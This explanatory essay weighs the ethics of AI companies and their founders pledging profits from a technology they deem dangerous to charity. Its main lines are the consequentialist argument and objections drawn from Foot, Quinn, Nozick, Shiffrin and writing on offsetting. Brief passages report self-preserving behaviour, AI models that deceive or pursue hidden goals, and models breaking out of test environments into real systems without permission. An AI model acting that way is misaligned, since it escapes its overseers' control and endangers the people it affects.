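# The ethics of funding philanthropy from the profits of a technology one considers dangerous

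## Who builds and gives, and the argument they rely on

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) say it could cause a catastrophe, and they have promised to give most of what they earn from it to charity. The biggest pledges come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares in the company, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to an Associated Press report published by KSL. Anthropic has said that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

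People have long asked whether it is acceptable to profit from something harmful and then spend the profits well. Fortunes made from dynamite, oil, tobacco and gambling all later paid for philanthropy, and The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) compares the AI money with the gifts of the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie and the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller. A builder, here, is a person or company that develops the dangerous technology and profits from it. Unlike Rockefeller, the AI builders state the danger themselves, in advance, and carry on building. They therefore need an argument for why this is acceptable.

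### The pledges

The $112 billion figure can be checked from the founders' shareholdings and the offer price. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* lists the holdings from the S-1, the registration document a company files before selling shares to the American public. Each founder has between 231 and 244 million shares, for a total of about 1.68 billion. The offer price was $83, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch. At that price, the seven stakes are worth about $140 billion, and 80% of that is $112 billion. The value of the pledges changes with the share price. In March 2026, when Anthropic's latest funding round implied a company value of $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same seven pledges at $37.8 billion. Their value roughly tripled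 in eight months, although the founders had not increased their pledges.

Legally, the founders' pledge is a voluntary promise about shares they still own. Because it promises money to charity in general, no particular charity could sue for it, and nothing obvious stops a founder from changing the amount or the date, or from dropping the pledge. Billionaires have a patchy record of keeping such promises. The giving also need not reduce the founders' control of the company. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a majority of the seven founders directs a single "Class F" share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on many corporate matters. The founders could give away every share they have pledged and still control that vote. However, an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board.

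The second giver is Anthropic itself, which announced a Public Benefit Fund on 18 October and committed 5% of its shares to it. That is nearly 850 million shares, worth about $80 billion at the $95 price that UA.News uses. Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, add that the board may put in a further 2% of the shares each time the company's value rises by half, starting at about $124.50 a share. Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to "specific populations", and that none of its equity will go to lobbying or political giving.

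The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, and this legal form has drawn more comment than the fund's size. Under American law, the company does not have to spend a minimum share of its assets each year or open its tax returns to the public, as a nonprofit foundation does. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told AFP that as a result "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, said in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that the fund has no duty to give anything away and that Anthropic could take back all the money if it chose. Anthropic defends the arrangement on grounds of flexibility and scale. It has promised to publish a report on its public benefit work and to say more about the fund's governance, so some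 of these arrangements may become more definite.

About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares to charity under a scheme in which the company adds more, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. It has reserved more than 550 million shares to meet pledges that staff made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's contribution could reach $53 billion. Much of this will arrive slowly, because many employees cannot sell or give the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and some of the gifts will go into donor-advised funds, accounts from which the donor recommends grants later.

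Pledging also gives employees some power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, describes a class of employee shares that have no economic value but carry votes on certain special matters. Employees hold these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. On thezvi's reading, founders and employees acting together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

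Anthropic says these commitments together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to public purposes. The parts described above come to a little under 18%, and later staff pledges may explain the gap. TechCrunch's headline total of $155–156 billion covers only the fund, the staff gifts and the company's match, and doesn't include the founders' 80%.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit business in 2019. After a reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business and owns about 26% of it. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), valued that stake at about $130 billion and announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and "AI resilience". The commitment has no published deadline. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, published in March 2026, Taylor (2026) said the Foundation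 expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. That minimum is under 1% of the stake's value.

In OpenAI's case, no individual gives up a fortune, because a nonprofit already holds the money. The nonprofit has no shareholders to claim it, so the law ties it to a charitable mission far more tightly than it ties the Anthropic founders' shares or Anthropic's fund. But the nonprofit is less separate from the business than this might suggest. Taylor signed the 2025 announcement as chair of OpenAI's board and the 2026 one as chair of the Foundation's board.

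### What the builders say about the danger

The ethical question gets much of its force from the assumption that these people really think the technology is dangerous, so what they have said about the danger matters. A sceptic might wonder whether their warnings are a form of advertising.

Anthropic's warnings are the starker. Besides the line about existential risk, its prospectus warns that its models could exhibit "self-preserving behaviors". Reuters, in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, sums up the company's position as a warning that its AI could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people. Roughly 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of the prospectus deal with risk factors, but that is weak evidence of anything, since companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Thezvi reads the filing as playing the danger down. On this reading, it mentions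 existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of making AI systems do what people intend as mostly ordinary engineering, because Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company to investors. If thezvi is right, the builders privately think the danger is greater than they state in their legal documents, which is the opposite of what the advertising theory would predict.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described another danger in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, quotes him on "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Amodei thinks AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs, and he argues that most of its economic effects are still to come. He ties the pledge directly to this worry: "Wealthy individuals have an obligation to help solve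 this problem." By his account, then, the founders' giving is partly a response to a harm their product may cause, and their fortunes are an instance of that harm.

OpenAI's statements are milder in tone than Anthropic's but overlap a good deal in content. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the Foundation's resilience programme, lists engineered pathogens, attacks on critical infrastructure, and models that "break out and behave in unpredictable ways", deceive people or pursue goals that nobody gave them. He writes that "No general purpose technology ever made itself safe", and compares AI to fire and electricity, which killed people until societies built up fire brigades, wiring codes and testing laboratories. He wants AI to get the same protection in years instead of decades. Zaremba describes a technology that does damage until institutions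 catch up, while Anthropic also considers it possible that nobody will be left to build those institutions. This difference affects how much each company's giving would have to achieve.

### Three givers and two gifts

Founders, employees and outside investors stand in different places, and an argument that excuses one of them may not excuse another.

A founder helps decide whether the company exists, what it builds and how fast. Anthropic's fund and the OpenAI Foundation are like founders in this respect, because the people who control the money also control the product. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. Each contributes skilled work and could leave, and for most of them, somebody similar would plausibly take the job. An outside investor supplies capital and may never work on the technology. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested early in Anthropic, and he and his wife,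 Cari Tuna, have since moved their stake into a nonprofit. The couple are also behind Coefficient Giving, a funder that has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and related causes. Amazon and Google each hold more than 5% of Anthropic. Defenders of the givers sometimes point out that much of the profit from a dangerous technology goes to people and firms that have pledged nothing.

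The gifts also differ in purpose. A mitigation gift is meant to reduce the harm or risk that the technology creates, such as paying an independent laboratory to test AI models for dangerous abilities. An unrelated gift supports a good cause that has nothing to do with that harm, such as malaria nets. The $50 million that Anthropic gave the city of San Francisco in the autumn of 2026 is presumably also an unrelated gift.

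Much of the money is clearly either an unrelated gift or mitigation of AI's harms. The OpenAI Foundation announced its first $100 million for life sciences in April, with Alzheimer's disease among the targets, and was later finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. Other spending is harder to classify. The Foundation's biosecurity work covers natural outbreaks as well as ones that AI helps to cause. Before it announced the fund, Anthropic had committed $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, which counts as mitigation if job losses are among the harms of AI, as Amodei says they are. A payment to a poor household counts as mitigation if AI made the household poor and as an unrelated gift otherwise.

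No one knows how the Anthropic money will be divided. Many of its staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where a donation does the most measurable good. Transformer expects AI safety organisations and political campaigns to be major beneficiaries, and thinks much of the money may also go to global health charities, such as those recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Three prominent people at Anthropic, including Amodei, have signed a public pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Like the founders' promise, this pledge is not legally binding.

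### The argument in four premises

Builders rarely state their reasoning as a formal argument. The argument below is pieced together from what they and their supporters say, and "we" means the builder.

1. The technology will be built whether or not we build it.
2. It goes better if we are among the leaders.
3. Our profits, given away, do great good.
4. An act that leaves the world better than the alternative is permissible.

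The conclusion is that building the technology, and giving away the proceeds, is permissible.

The argument depends on comparing what happens if the builder takes part with the counterfactual, what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that rivals will build AI even if a company stays out, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the company joins in and behaves carefully, the chance falls to 9%. Its presence then makes everyone a little safer, and its charitable gifts are a further benefit. But if one more competitor makes the others hurry, and the chance rises to 11% instead, the company has added a percentage point of risk, and the case for building depends on whether its gifts can make up for that. Finally, suppose that nobody would have built the technology without this company. The comparison is then between 9% and zero, so the gifts have to make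 up for the entire risk.

So the three cases differ greatly in how much the justification for building depends on the gifts. The builder hardly needs them if premises 1 and 2 are both true, but relies on them heavily if either is false.

The evidence that builders accept Premise 1 is mostly in their conduct. Amodei has called for the industry to slow its pace, yet thezvi concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will not slow down alone. It will admit outside evaluators, but it thinks a slowdown does no good unless it covers the whole industry. That reasoning works only if the other companies would carry on regardless. By thezvi's account, Anthropic also claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up its own AI research.

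Anthropic's founders have stated Premise 2 most plainly. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) gives their view that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technical development and sales. Part of the reasoning is that some safety research requires an advanced model to experiment on. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023), for example, describes Anthropic researchers planning a version of Claude with a hidden goal, to test whether standard training methods would remove the deception. It is less clear that such research requires selling a model to the public. The commercial half of the premise rests on cost, and thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing capacity at roughly $800 billion.

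Premise 3 appears in both companies' statements. Taylor wrote in 2025 that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more the nonprofit's stake will be worth and the more the nonprofit can spend on philanthropy. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Associated Press in May 2026 that she expected the company's success to lead to more support for disease research and for sharing prosperity around the world, as Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writings influence many donors in the technology industry, called the coming money "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. The premise assumes that the money arrives, that the givers spend it well, and that less of it would have reached charity if other people had earned the profits. Kumar Garg, who runs the nonprofit Renaissance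 Philanthropy, warned that spending on this scale "is hard" and does not follow automatically from having the funds. The premise is also awkward because the gifts consist of shares, which gain value when the technology sells and could lose value in a slowdown for safety's sake.

Premise 4, the philosophical one, is that whether an act is permissible depends on its total effects, so a gain to one person can offset a loss to another. Builders seldom state it, but without it the other three premises describe some good results without showing that building the technology is permissible. Philosophers who judge acts by their consequences accept something close to this premise, but many others do not.

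Each premise has critics. Historians and economists can dispute premise 1 by arguing that a leading company makes a technology arrive sooner or grow bigger than it otherwise would have. The race effect, the extra risk that arises because one more competitor makes all of them hurry, counts against premise 2. People who worry about conflicts of interest say that someone with billions of dollars at stake is badly placed to judge whether premises 1 and 2 are true. Charities and watchdogs that refuse the money cast doubt on premise 3, because a gift that makes a watchdog less independent may do less good than one would expect from its size. Those who believe in a negative duty, a duty not to harm others as distinct from a duty to help them, reject premise 4 because they think some harms are wrong even when the overall result is good. Critics of moral offsetting, doing a good act to cancel the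 wrongness of a harmful one, also reject premise 4. They can accept that the gifts in premise 3 do good but deny that this makes the harm permissible. Some philosophers accept premise 1 but object to premise 4 because a person who joins in a wrong may share responsibility for it even if someone else was ready to step in. Those who think that repair should not depend on the builder's generosity object to premises 3 and 4 together, because they think the people who bear the risk should have a say in what would make up for it.

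## The objection that one should not cause the harm in the first place

When a builder promises to spend its profits on repairing the damage it does, an obvious objection is that it should not do the damage in the first place, however many lives its gifts save. This objection contradicts premise 4 of the builder's argument, which says that an act is permissible if it leaves the world better than the alternative.

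Suppose a factory owner plans to spill solvent into a river, knowing that it will make some people downstream ill. She first sets aside enough money to pay for the full clean-up, the medical bills and a new children's hospital. Nearly everyone would say that she still must not spill the solvent. The objection rests on four reasons. First, duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help, so funding the hospital doesn't entitle her to poison anyone. Second, people owe repair for wrongs they have already done, and offering it doesn't permit them to commit new ones. Third, some harms, above all death, cannot be repaired. Fourth, the people downstream never agreed to the arrangement.

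An AI company differs from the factory owner in ways that could matter. She knows her factory will make people ill, whereas the company imposes a risk. Its product is also useful, and much of the harm would come from how other people use it. Most people accept some kinds of harm, such as a surgeon's incisions or the serious injuries that a vaccine maker knows its product will cause in a few of the millions who take it. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on whether an AI company is more like the factory owner, the surgeon or the vaccine maker.

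### Critics who want no company to build

The bluntest current version of the objection comes from people who want nobody to build AI that far exceeds human abilities. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a globally coordinated halt. They want governments to take away the companies' "unfettered power to build doomsday devices" without giving the companies a vote. On this view, how a company uses its revenue makes no difference. They grant that if OpenAI closed, some other company or country would carry on, so they direct their demand mainly at governments. Their objection is incomplete as a criticism of any one company, because a good case for everyone stopping together doesn't by itself show that each company ought to stop alone.

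Some people who have worked inside the companies make a narrower complaint. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, said in September 2026 that the two companies care more about beating each other and their foreign competitors to the most advanced model than about safety (Fortune, 2026). His criticism is about how the companies build AI, so a more careful company could in principle answer it.

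Since Anthropic's shares began trading, commentators have turned to the giving itself. The columnist Matthew d’Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, puts the combined pledges of the founders, the staff and the company at $390 billion, based on the opening share price of $111.50. He denies that this vindicates Anthropic ("No. Absolutely not") and calls the company's story one of "hubris presenting itself as morality". The philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, observes that utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good they produce, often find it easy to persuade themselves that what suits them is good for everybody. These are mostly charges against the givers' character. Vain people can do permissible things, so neither charge settles whether anyone may build the technology.

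### Harming and failing to help

The best-known modern defence of the idea that negative duties are stricter than positive ones is Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). In one of her cases, five hospital patients will die unless the staff manufacture a certain gas, but making it will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, who cannot be moved. Foot thought the staff must not make the gas, although they wish the sixth patient no harm. In another case, a hospital can use its small stock of a drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who each need a fifth. Foot thought the staff may save the five. In both cases, saving the five means that one person dies. She argued that the staff with the drug are choosing between two duties to help, so they may save the greater number, while the staff who make the gas would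 break a duty not to kill in order to carry out a duty to help.

A builder whose product kills some people and cures others looks a lot like the hospital that makes the gas. It might instead compare itself to another of Foot's examples, the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between a track with five men on it and a track with one. The driver may steer towards the one, because he will kill somebody either way and should kill as few as possible. A company that had already released a dangerous system, and could limit the damage only by building a better one, might be in the driver's position. A company that is still deciding whether to start is not, because if it stays out, any harm that follows is done by others.

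In *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989), Warren Quinn refined the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Roughly, a person does harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is a failure to prevent it. Quinn added that letting an object carry on can also count as doing harm. Suppose a train is running by itself towards five people who need rescue, and a man is trapped on the track ahead. Someone on board could stop the train but lets it run because he wants to reach the five. Quinn counted this as harming the trapped man, even though the person on board takes no action. By the same reasoning, a company would be doing harm if it let an AI system keep running for the sake of the system's work while that work injured people.

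Quinn also tried to explain why the difference matters. If others could injure a man whenever the total benefit was large enough, he argued, the man's body and life would not really belong to him but would be resources for everyone to use. For his body and life to be his own, his refusal has to count even against the greater needs of other people.

Devine (1987), in *Acting and Refraining/Intention and Foresight*, remarked that people commonly think negative duties are stricter than positive ones, and almost as commonly demand a defence of this idea. The demand comes especially from those who see the idea as "a mere apology for the privileges of the wealthy and secure", because they suspect it lets the rich say they have harmed nobody and therefore owe the poor very little. In the AI case, the distinction works against some of the richest people alive, since the objection is that they should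 not cause the harm in the first place.

Builders can reply that they wouldn't do most of the harm themselves. If a terrorist uses an AI model to make a pathogen, the terrorist is the killer, and the company at most made the killing easier. But this reply covers only some of the dangers Dario Amodei warns about. His January 2026 essay, as summarised in NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*, sorts them into autonomous systems, misuse by individuals, misuse by states, and economic disruption. Only the two kinds of misuse depend on someone else choosing to do harm. Job losses would come from customers using the product as the company intends. When a system acts on its own, the harm doesn't depend on any other person's choice. In the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic announced that models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without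 permission, according to Fortune.

The reply also gets weaker as the harm becomes more predictable. A shopkeeper can innocently sell rat poison to a stranger, but not to a man who has just said he hates his wife. An AI company seems to fall somewhere between these two cases, because it expects a few of its customers to attempt something terrible but doesn't know which ones.

A deeper reply rejects the distinction altogether. Shelly Kagan argued in *The Limits of Morality* (1989) that the distinction's defenders have failed to define it in a way that both fits people's judgements about cases and gives a reason to care about it. For example, switching off a life-support machine looks like letting a patient die when the doctor does it and like killing when a greedy heir does it, although both make the same movement. If Kagan is right, the factory owner's hospital counts in her favour as directly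 as the poisoned river counts against her.

Kagan's view only partly helps the builder, though. He denied that there is a special rule against doing harm for the sake of the best outcome, but he also denied that people may settle for less than the best outcome. Premise 4 only requires the builder to do better than one alternative, while on Kagan's view it would have to choose the best of all its options, which might mean building more slowly. The founders would also struggle to justify keeping a fifth of their shares, worth about $4 billion per founder at the offer price.

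### Repair as second best

Someone who breaks a neighbour's window owes her a new one, but paying for it doesn't show that breaking the window was all right. The legal philosopher John Gardner argued in *What Is Tort Law For?* (2011) that the reasons for a duty remain after someone has failed in it, and that repair is the next best way to act on them. If Gardner is right, someone who plans both the breakage and the repair has misunderstood the duty, because he can still leave the window unbroken.

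Yet the claim that repair must never be part of the plan is too strong. In the United States, vaccine makers pay a small tax on each dose into a fund that compensates people whom the vaccines injure, and few people object. Like the factory owner, the vaccine makers pay for the damage before it happens. But the people who run the risk of a vaccine are also the people it protects, they or their parents agree to it, and a regulator with no stake in the maker's profits has approved it. The factory owner's mistake is to treat her payment as a substitute for permission.

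Some of the builders' giving isn't repair. A mitigation gift that prevents a harm is more like fitting a filter to the factory's pipe than cleaning the river afterwards, and a critic who objects to planned repair has no reason to object to a filter. The critic can still say that the owner should fit the filter before she opens the valve, and that it is odd to call it a gift when she owed it to her neighbours anyway. An unrelated gift is like the children's hospital, which is good to build but does nothing for the people who drink from the river.

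In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks why people shouldn't be allowed to do whatever they like to each other, as long as they fully compensate the victims. One of his answers is that this would give the whole gain to the person who acts. Full compensation puts the victim back where she started, but if the other person had needed her agreement first, she could have held out for a share of the gain. In the AI case, a public that could refuse might have asked for a slower pace or a share in ownership. A company that chooses its own gift never has to find out what terms the public would have accepted.

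Another of Nozick's answers is that allowing people to cause harm if they pay compensation would create fear. If anyone could break your arm as long as they compensated you, you would be afraid even if nobody ever did it, and nobody would compensate you for the fear. He thought this was a reason to forbid frightening acts outright. AI companies plausibly cause some fear of this kind when they announce that their own product might kill everyone, although critics are unlikely to want them to keep quiet about the danger.

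Compensation also requires someone to receive it. Money can go to a dead person's family, but it can't make up the loss to the person who died. Human extinction would leave no one to compensate, so the pledges cannot repair the worst outcome that Anthropic's prospectus describes. They could at most make that outcome less likely, which is a different defence and depends on how large the risk is compared with what the gifts achieve.

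### Consent to the risk

A surgeon may cut because the patient has agreed and stands to gain. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), Seana Shiffrin tested how much the agreement matters if the person does gain. In her example, a wealthy man wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island but cannot speak to them. He drops gold bars worth $5 million each from a plane, taking care not to hit anybody, but one breaks an islander's arm. The islander keeps the gold and admits that he is better off overall. Shiffrin thinks he still has a serious complaint, and that the donor owes him an apology and compensation for the arm.

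She compares this with a rescuer who has to break an unconscious man's arm to save him from a greater harm, and who does nothing wrong for that reason. Shiffrin calls the gold a pure benefit, a good that doesn't rescue anyone from anything bad. She concludes that a pure benefit does not justify harming someone who hasn't consented, even if the benefit is large and goes to the person harmed.

AI could bring faster economic growth, which is mostly a pure benefit for people who already live comfortably, and a cure for cancer, which prevents harm and so is a much better excuse for causing some. But the comparison with the rescuer fails in two ways. He can't ask the unconscious man for permission, but most of the people AI puts at risk are awake and have governments that could speak for them. He also harms the same person he helps, whereas the person a new pathogen kills need not be the one a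 new drug would have saved. A healthy twenty-year-old also has less to gain from medical breakthroughs than a dying patient.

A common reply is that a demand for consent would rule out all innovation. Cars, aircraft and electricity have all killed people who never agreed to the risk, and even an ordinary drive to the shops carries a small risk of doing so. This is a good reply to anyone who demands every individual's agreement. Nozick admitted that it is hard to specify, within a theory of individual rights, how small a risk must be before it stops violating anyone's rights. Forbidding every risky act would make normal life impossible. He tentatively proposed allowing many ordinary risky activities on condition that people pay for the damage they cause, and letting society forbid activities that are too dangerous. If a ban seriously disadvantages some people, as when epileptics may not drive,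 the others owe them compensation. But society can forbid someone to play Russian roulette with other people's heads without owing him anything.

Amodei has put the chance that AI's development ends "very, very badly" at 25%, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in The Information. Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver carries a risk of roughly 17%, though the comparison is rough because a very bad outcome need not kill everyone and the 25% covers the development of AI as a whole. Anthropic's own share of the risk is unknown, and by the company's reasoning it could be below zero if its presence makes other developers safer. Still, 25% is too high for building advanced AI to be comparable to driving. Drivers also impose much the same small risk on each other and nearly everyone gains from the roads, whereas the few thousand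 people building AI create a risk that billions bear.

Some kind of public permission seems the natural middle ground between requiring everyone's consent and requiring no one's. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years on its safety teams, argues that anyone making a decision that risks disaster should seek the broadest legitimate authority the circumstances allow, and should at least involve people who have no conflict of interest. A company building the technology can answer that it operates legally, in countries whose elected governments could stop it. But this is weak permission, because a legislature that hasn't acted may not have considered the matter, and people in other countries bear the risk too.

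### The benefits of the technology

The strongest point in the builders' favour is probably that building AI may also do good, whereas the factory owner's spill helps nobody. If AI ends common diseases and makes poor countries rich, those benefits come from the same act as the harms, and a verdict that ignores them is incomplete.

Some people think these benefits are so large that the gifts hardly matter. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio", as quoted in Axios' *Silicon Valley's perversion of philanthropy* (2023). The economist Robert Barro argued similarly in 2007 that Bill Gates's foundation was unlikely to do as much for society as Microsoft. Andreessen's ratio comes from an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. But this estimate is an average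 for American business as a whole, based on ordinary economic statistics. It can't show that a particular technology is worth its risks, especially when the main risk is an unprecedented disaster.

Andreessen also claims that slowing AI down will kill people, and that deaths AI would have prevented if it had been built are "a form of murder". This assumes that the distinction between doing and allowing harm doesn't matter morally. If it does matter, a company that declines to build AI kills nobody and at most fails to rescue people, which is sometimes permissible if the rescue would endanger others. The charge has more force against governments that forbid everyone to build AI, because stopping a rescuer is closer to doing harm than failing to rescue is. Campaigners for a halt therefore can't dismiss these deaths just by saying that the duty not to harm comes first.

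Amodei is wary of arguing from promised cures. When a director suggested a publicity campaign about things like drug discovery, he immediately refused, according to 凤凰网. In a comment that Willison (2026) posted in August, he wrote that the claim that AI will cure cancer is now "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that most people think it deceptive. He was writing about winning trust, but the timing of the evidence also matters ethically. A vaccine maker shows in trials that its product helps far more people than it hurts before selling it to millions. AI builders are asking people to accept the risk now, while many of the largest benefits are still forecasts. It is also unclear how many of those benefits require dangerous systems. If narrower tools made for chemistry or medicine could deliver most of the cures, the cures would do little to justify building anything riskier.

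Finally, even people who think the duty not to harm is strict usually allow it to give way when enough is at stake. Nozick, who defended rights more firmly than most, left open whether someone may violate them to avert a moral catastrophe. A builder who believes its work makes human extinction less likely can appeal to this exception. But that work might also cause the catastrophe it is supposed to prevent. The exception is easiest to accept when the harm is small and certain and clearly prevents a much bigger one, as when firefighters blow up a house to save a city.

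In less certain cases, Saunders would allow people to impose significant risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms wouldn't be enough, he writes, but ten times might be, if the people making the estimate are confident they aren't wrong by a factor of ten. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but calculations showed beyond reasonable doubt that it would not. Saunders says he could have accepted the test on that basis, but that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom would probably have been too high. He doubts that anyone can do a comparable calculation for AI.

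These thresholds are Saunders's own guesses. His reason for wanting a strict rule is more persuasive. He thinks people caught up in a race misjudge the consequences of their actions, so they will get better results by following firm principles than by trusting their own estimates. This argument doesn't depend on Foot or Quinn, so a reader who agrees with Kagan about doing and allowing could still accept it. By Saunders's standard, a company that lowered the total risk could be justified in building the technology, but it would need far stronger evidence than its own belief that the world is safer with it in the race.

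## Whether a gift can offset a harm or a risk

A company that admits the technology it builds adds to the danger may still hope that its gifts cancel what it adds, much as an airline passenger pays for new trees and then thinks of the flight as harmless. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can offset a harm or risk this way, and they have mostly argued about carbon, meat and motor boats.

### What counts as an offset

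*The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, by John, Askell and Wilkinson, opens with an example in which Hiroki drops a brick over Gemma's foot. If he catches it in time, he prevents the harm. If it breaks her foot and he pays her hospital bills, he compensates her, although he has still wronged her. He could also give the money to people he never hurt, through UNICEF or a charity that protects bricklayers' feet. If he gives so that dropping the brick will have been all right, he is attempting a moral offset. If he gives to UNICEF every Christmas and wasn't thinking about the brick, he is just being generous.

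John and colleagues also count prevention and compensation as "offsetting" when the aim is to make a harmful act permissible. The controversy is about gifts to strangers, since no one objects to preventing the harm itself, for example by catching a brick before it hits someone.

A builder's gifts can take any of these forms. If Anthropic pays for a test that stops one of its own models from helping a poisoner, that is like catching the brick. If the test stops a competitor's model, Anthropic has protected people from a harm it wasn't causing, which is more like the bricklayers' charity. Both are mitigation gifts. Paying for malaria nets, the standard example of an unrelated gift, is like the donation to UNICEF.

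### Carbon, the most favourable case

Carbon offsets make moral offsetting look easy, because the person who buys them may harm nobody on balance. In his lecture *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, Broome (2012) uses a rough estimate that someone born in a rich country in 1950 will emit about 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a lifetime. These emissions shorten other people's lives by some months in total. Broome calls this an injustice and concludes that each of us should cause no net emissions, which we can achieve by having a tonne removed for every tonne we add. The atmosphere warms by the same amount whichever carbon dioxide molecules are in it, so the buyer does no harm through climate change, and Broome insists that offsetting "is not a sort of compensation".

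He thinks compensation would fail. A duty of justice is a duty to particular people, but one person's emissions harm a large part of humanity over a long period, so nobody could pay the victims one by one. Nobody knows how much they would be due, either.

Broome also compares offsetting with giving to an unrelated charity. For a few hundred dollars a year, a person can cancel their emissions and extend other people's lives by a day or two. A tuberculosis charity could use the same money to cure somebody and extend her life by many years. If the only aim were to improve the world, Broome says, people should keep emitting and give the money to the charity. He thinks they must cancel their emissions anyway, because they owe it to those they would otherwise harm. By the same reasoning, donating malaria nets could do more good per dollar than any AI safety grant and still not fulfill an AI developer's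 duty to the people it endangers.

Real offsets often fall short of Broome's ideal. Baras (2022), in *Carbon Offsetting*, points out that trees rot and release most of their carbon within about a hundred years, while the fossil carbon would have stayed underground for millions. A wind farm that the buyer helps to fund might have been built without the buyer's money. Baras also describes leakage, where a buyer saves one forest and the loggers move to another.

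John and colleagues have a deeper objection. Weather is chaotic, so emitting carbon in one place and capturing it in another leads to different storms in different places decades later, and those storms kill different people. They conclude that a passenger who offsets a flight resembles an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire safety in poor countries and prevents at least as many deaths.

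Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset*, answer a similar objection with a lottery example. If you shake a bag before someone draws a numbered ball from it to decide who will suffer a harm, you probably change who gets hurt, but you don't make any particular person more likely to be hurt. Barry and Cullity think emitting and offsetting is like shaking the bag, if you buy enough offsets at the right times. We don't usually call it reckless to press the button at a pedestrian crossing, though that also changes which accidents happen later.

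This seems right about carbon, though John and colleagues have a counterexample. A mercenary fires into the air so that the bullets will come down on a crowd of civilians, then regrets it and throws the crowd her bulletproof vest. Even if the vest returns each person's chance of death to what it was before she fired, she has still done something terrible. But she was trying to kill people when she fired, and that may explain most of our reaction. Airline passengers and AI companies don't want anyone to die.

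### Buying the right to kill

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known objection to offsetting while trying to defend it. In *Ethics Offsets* (2015), he saw nothing wrong with offsetting a flight, but then applied the same reasoning to murder. He took an estimate that global health charities could save a life for $3,340 and multiplied it by a hundred to be safe. A millionaire could then kill a man he dislikes, donate $334,000, and be confident of having saved at least one life in exchange.

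Alexander removed the obvious complications. The murder looks like a heart attack, the victim has no family or friends who will miss him, and the millionaire donates to the police to make up for any time they waste. If saving distant strangers seems too unlike killing a neighbour, the millionaire can save ten people from the victim's town. Alexander's best remaining objection was that the murder sets a precedent that less scrupulous people might follow without donating. He suspected that a rich enough murderer could offset that as well.

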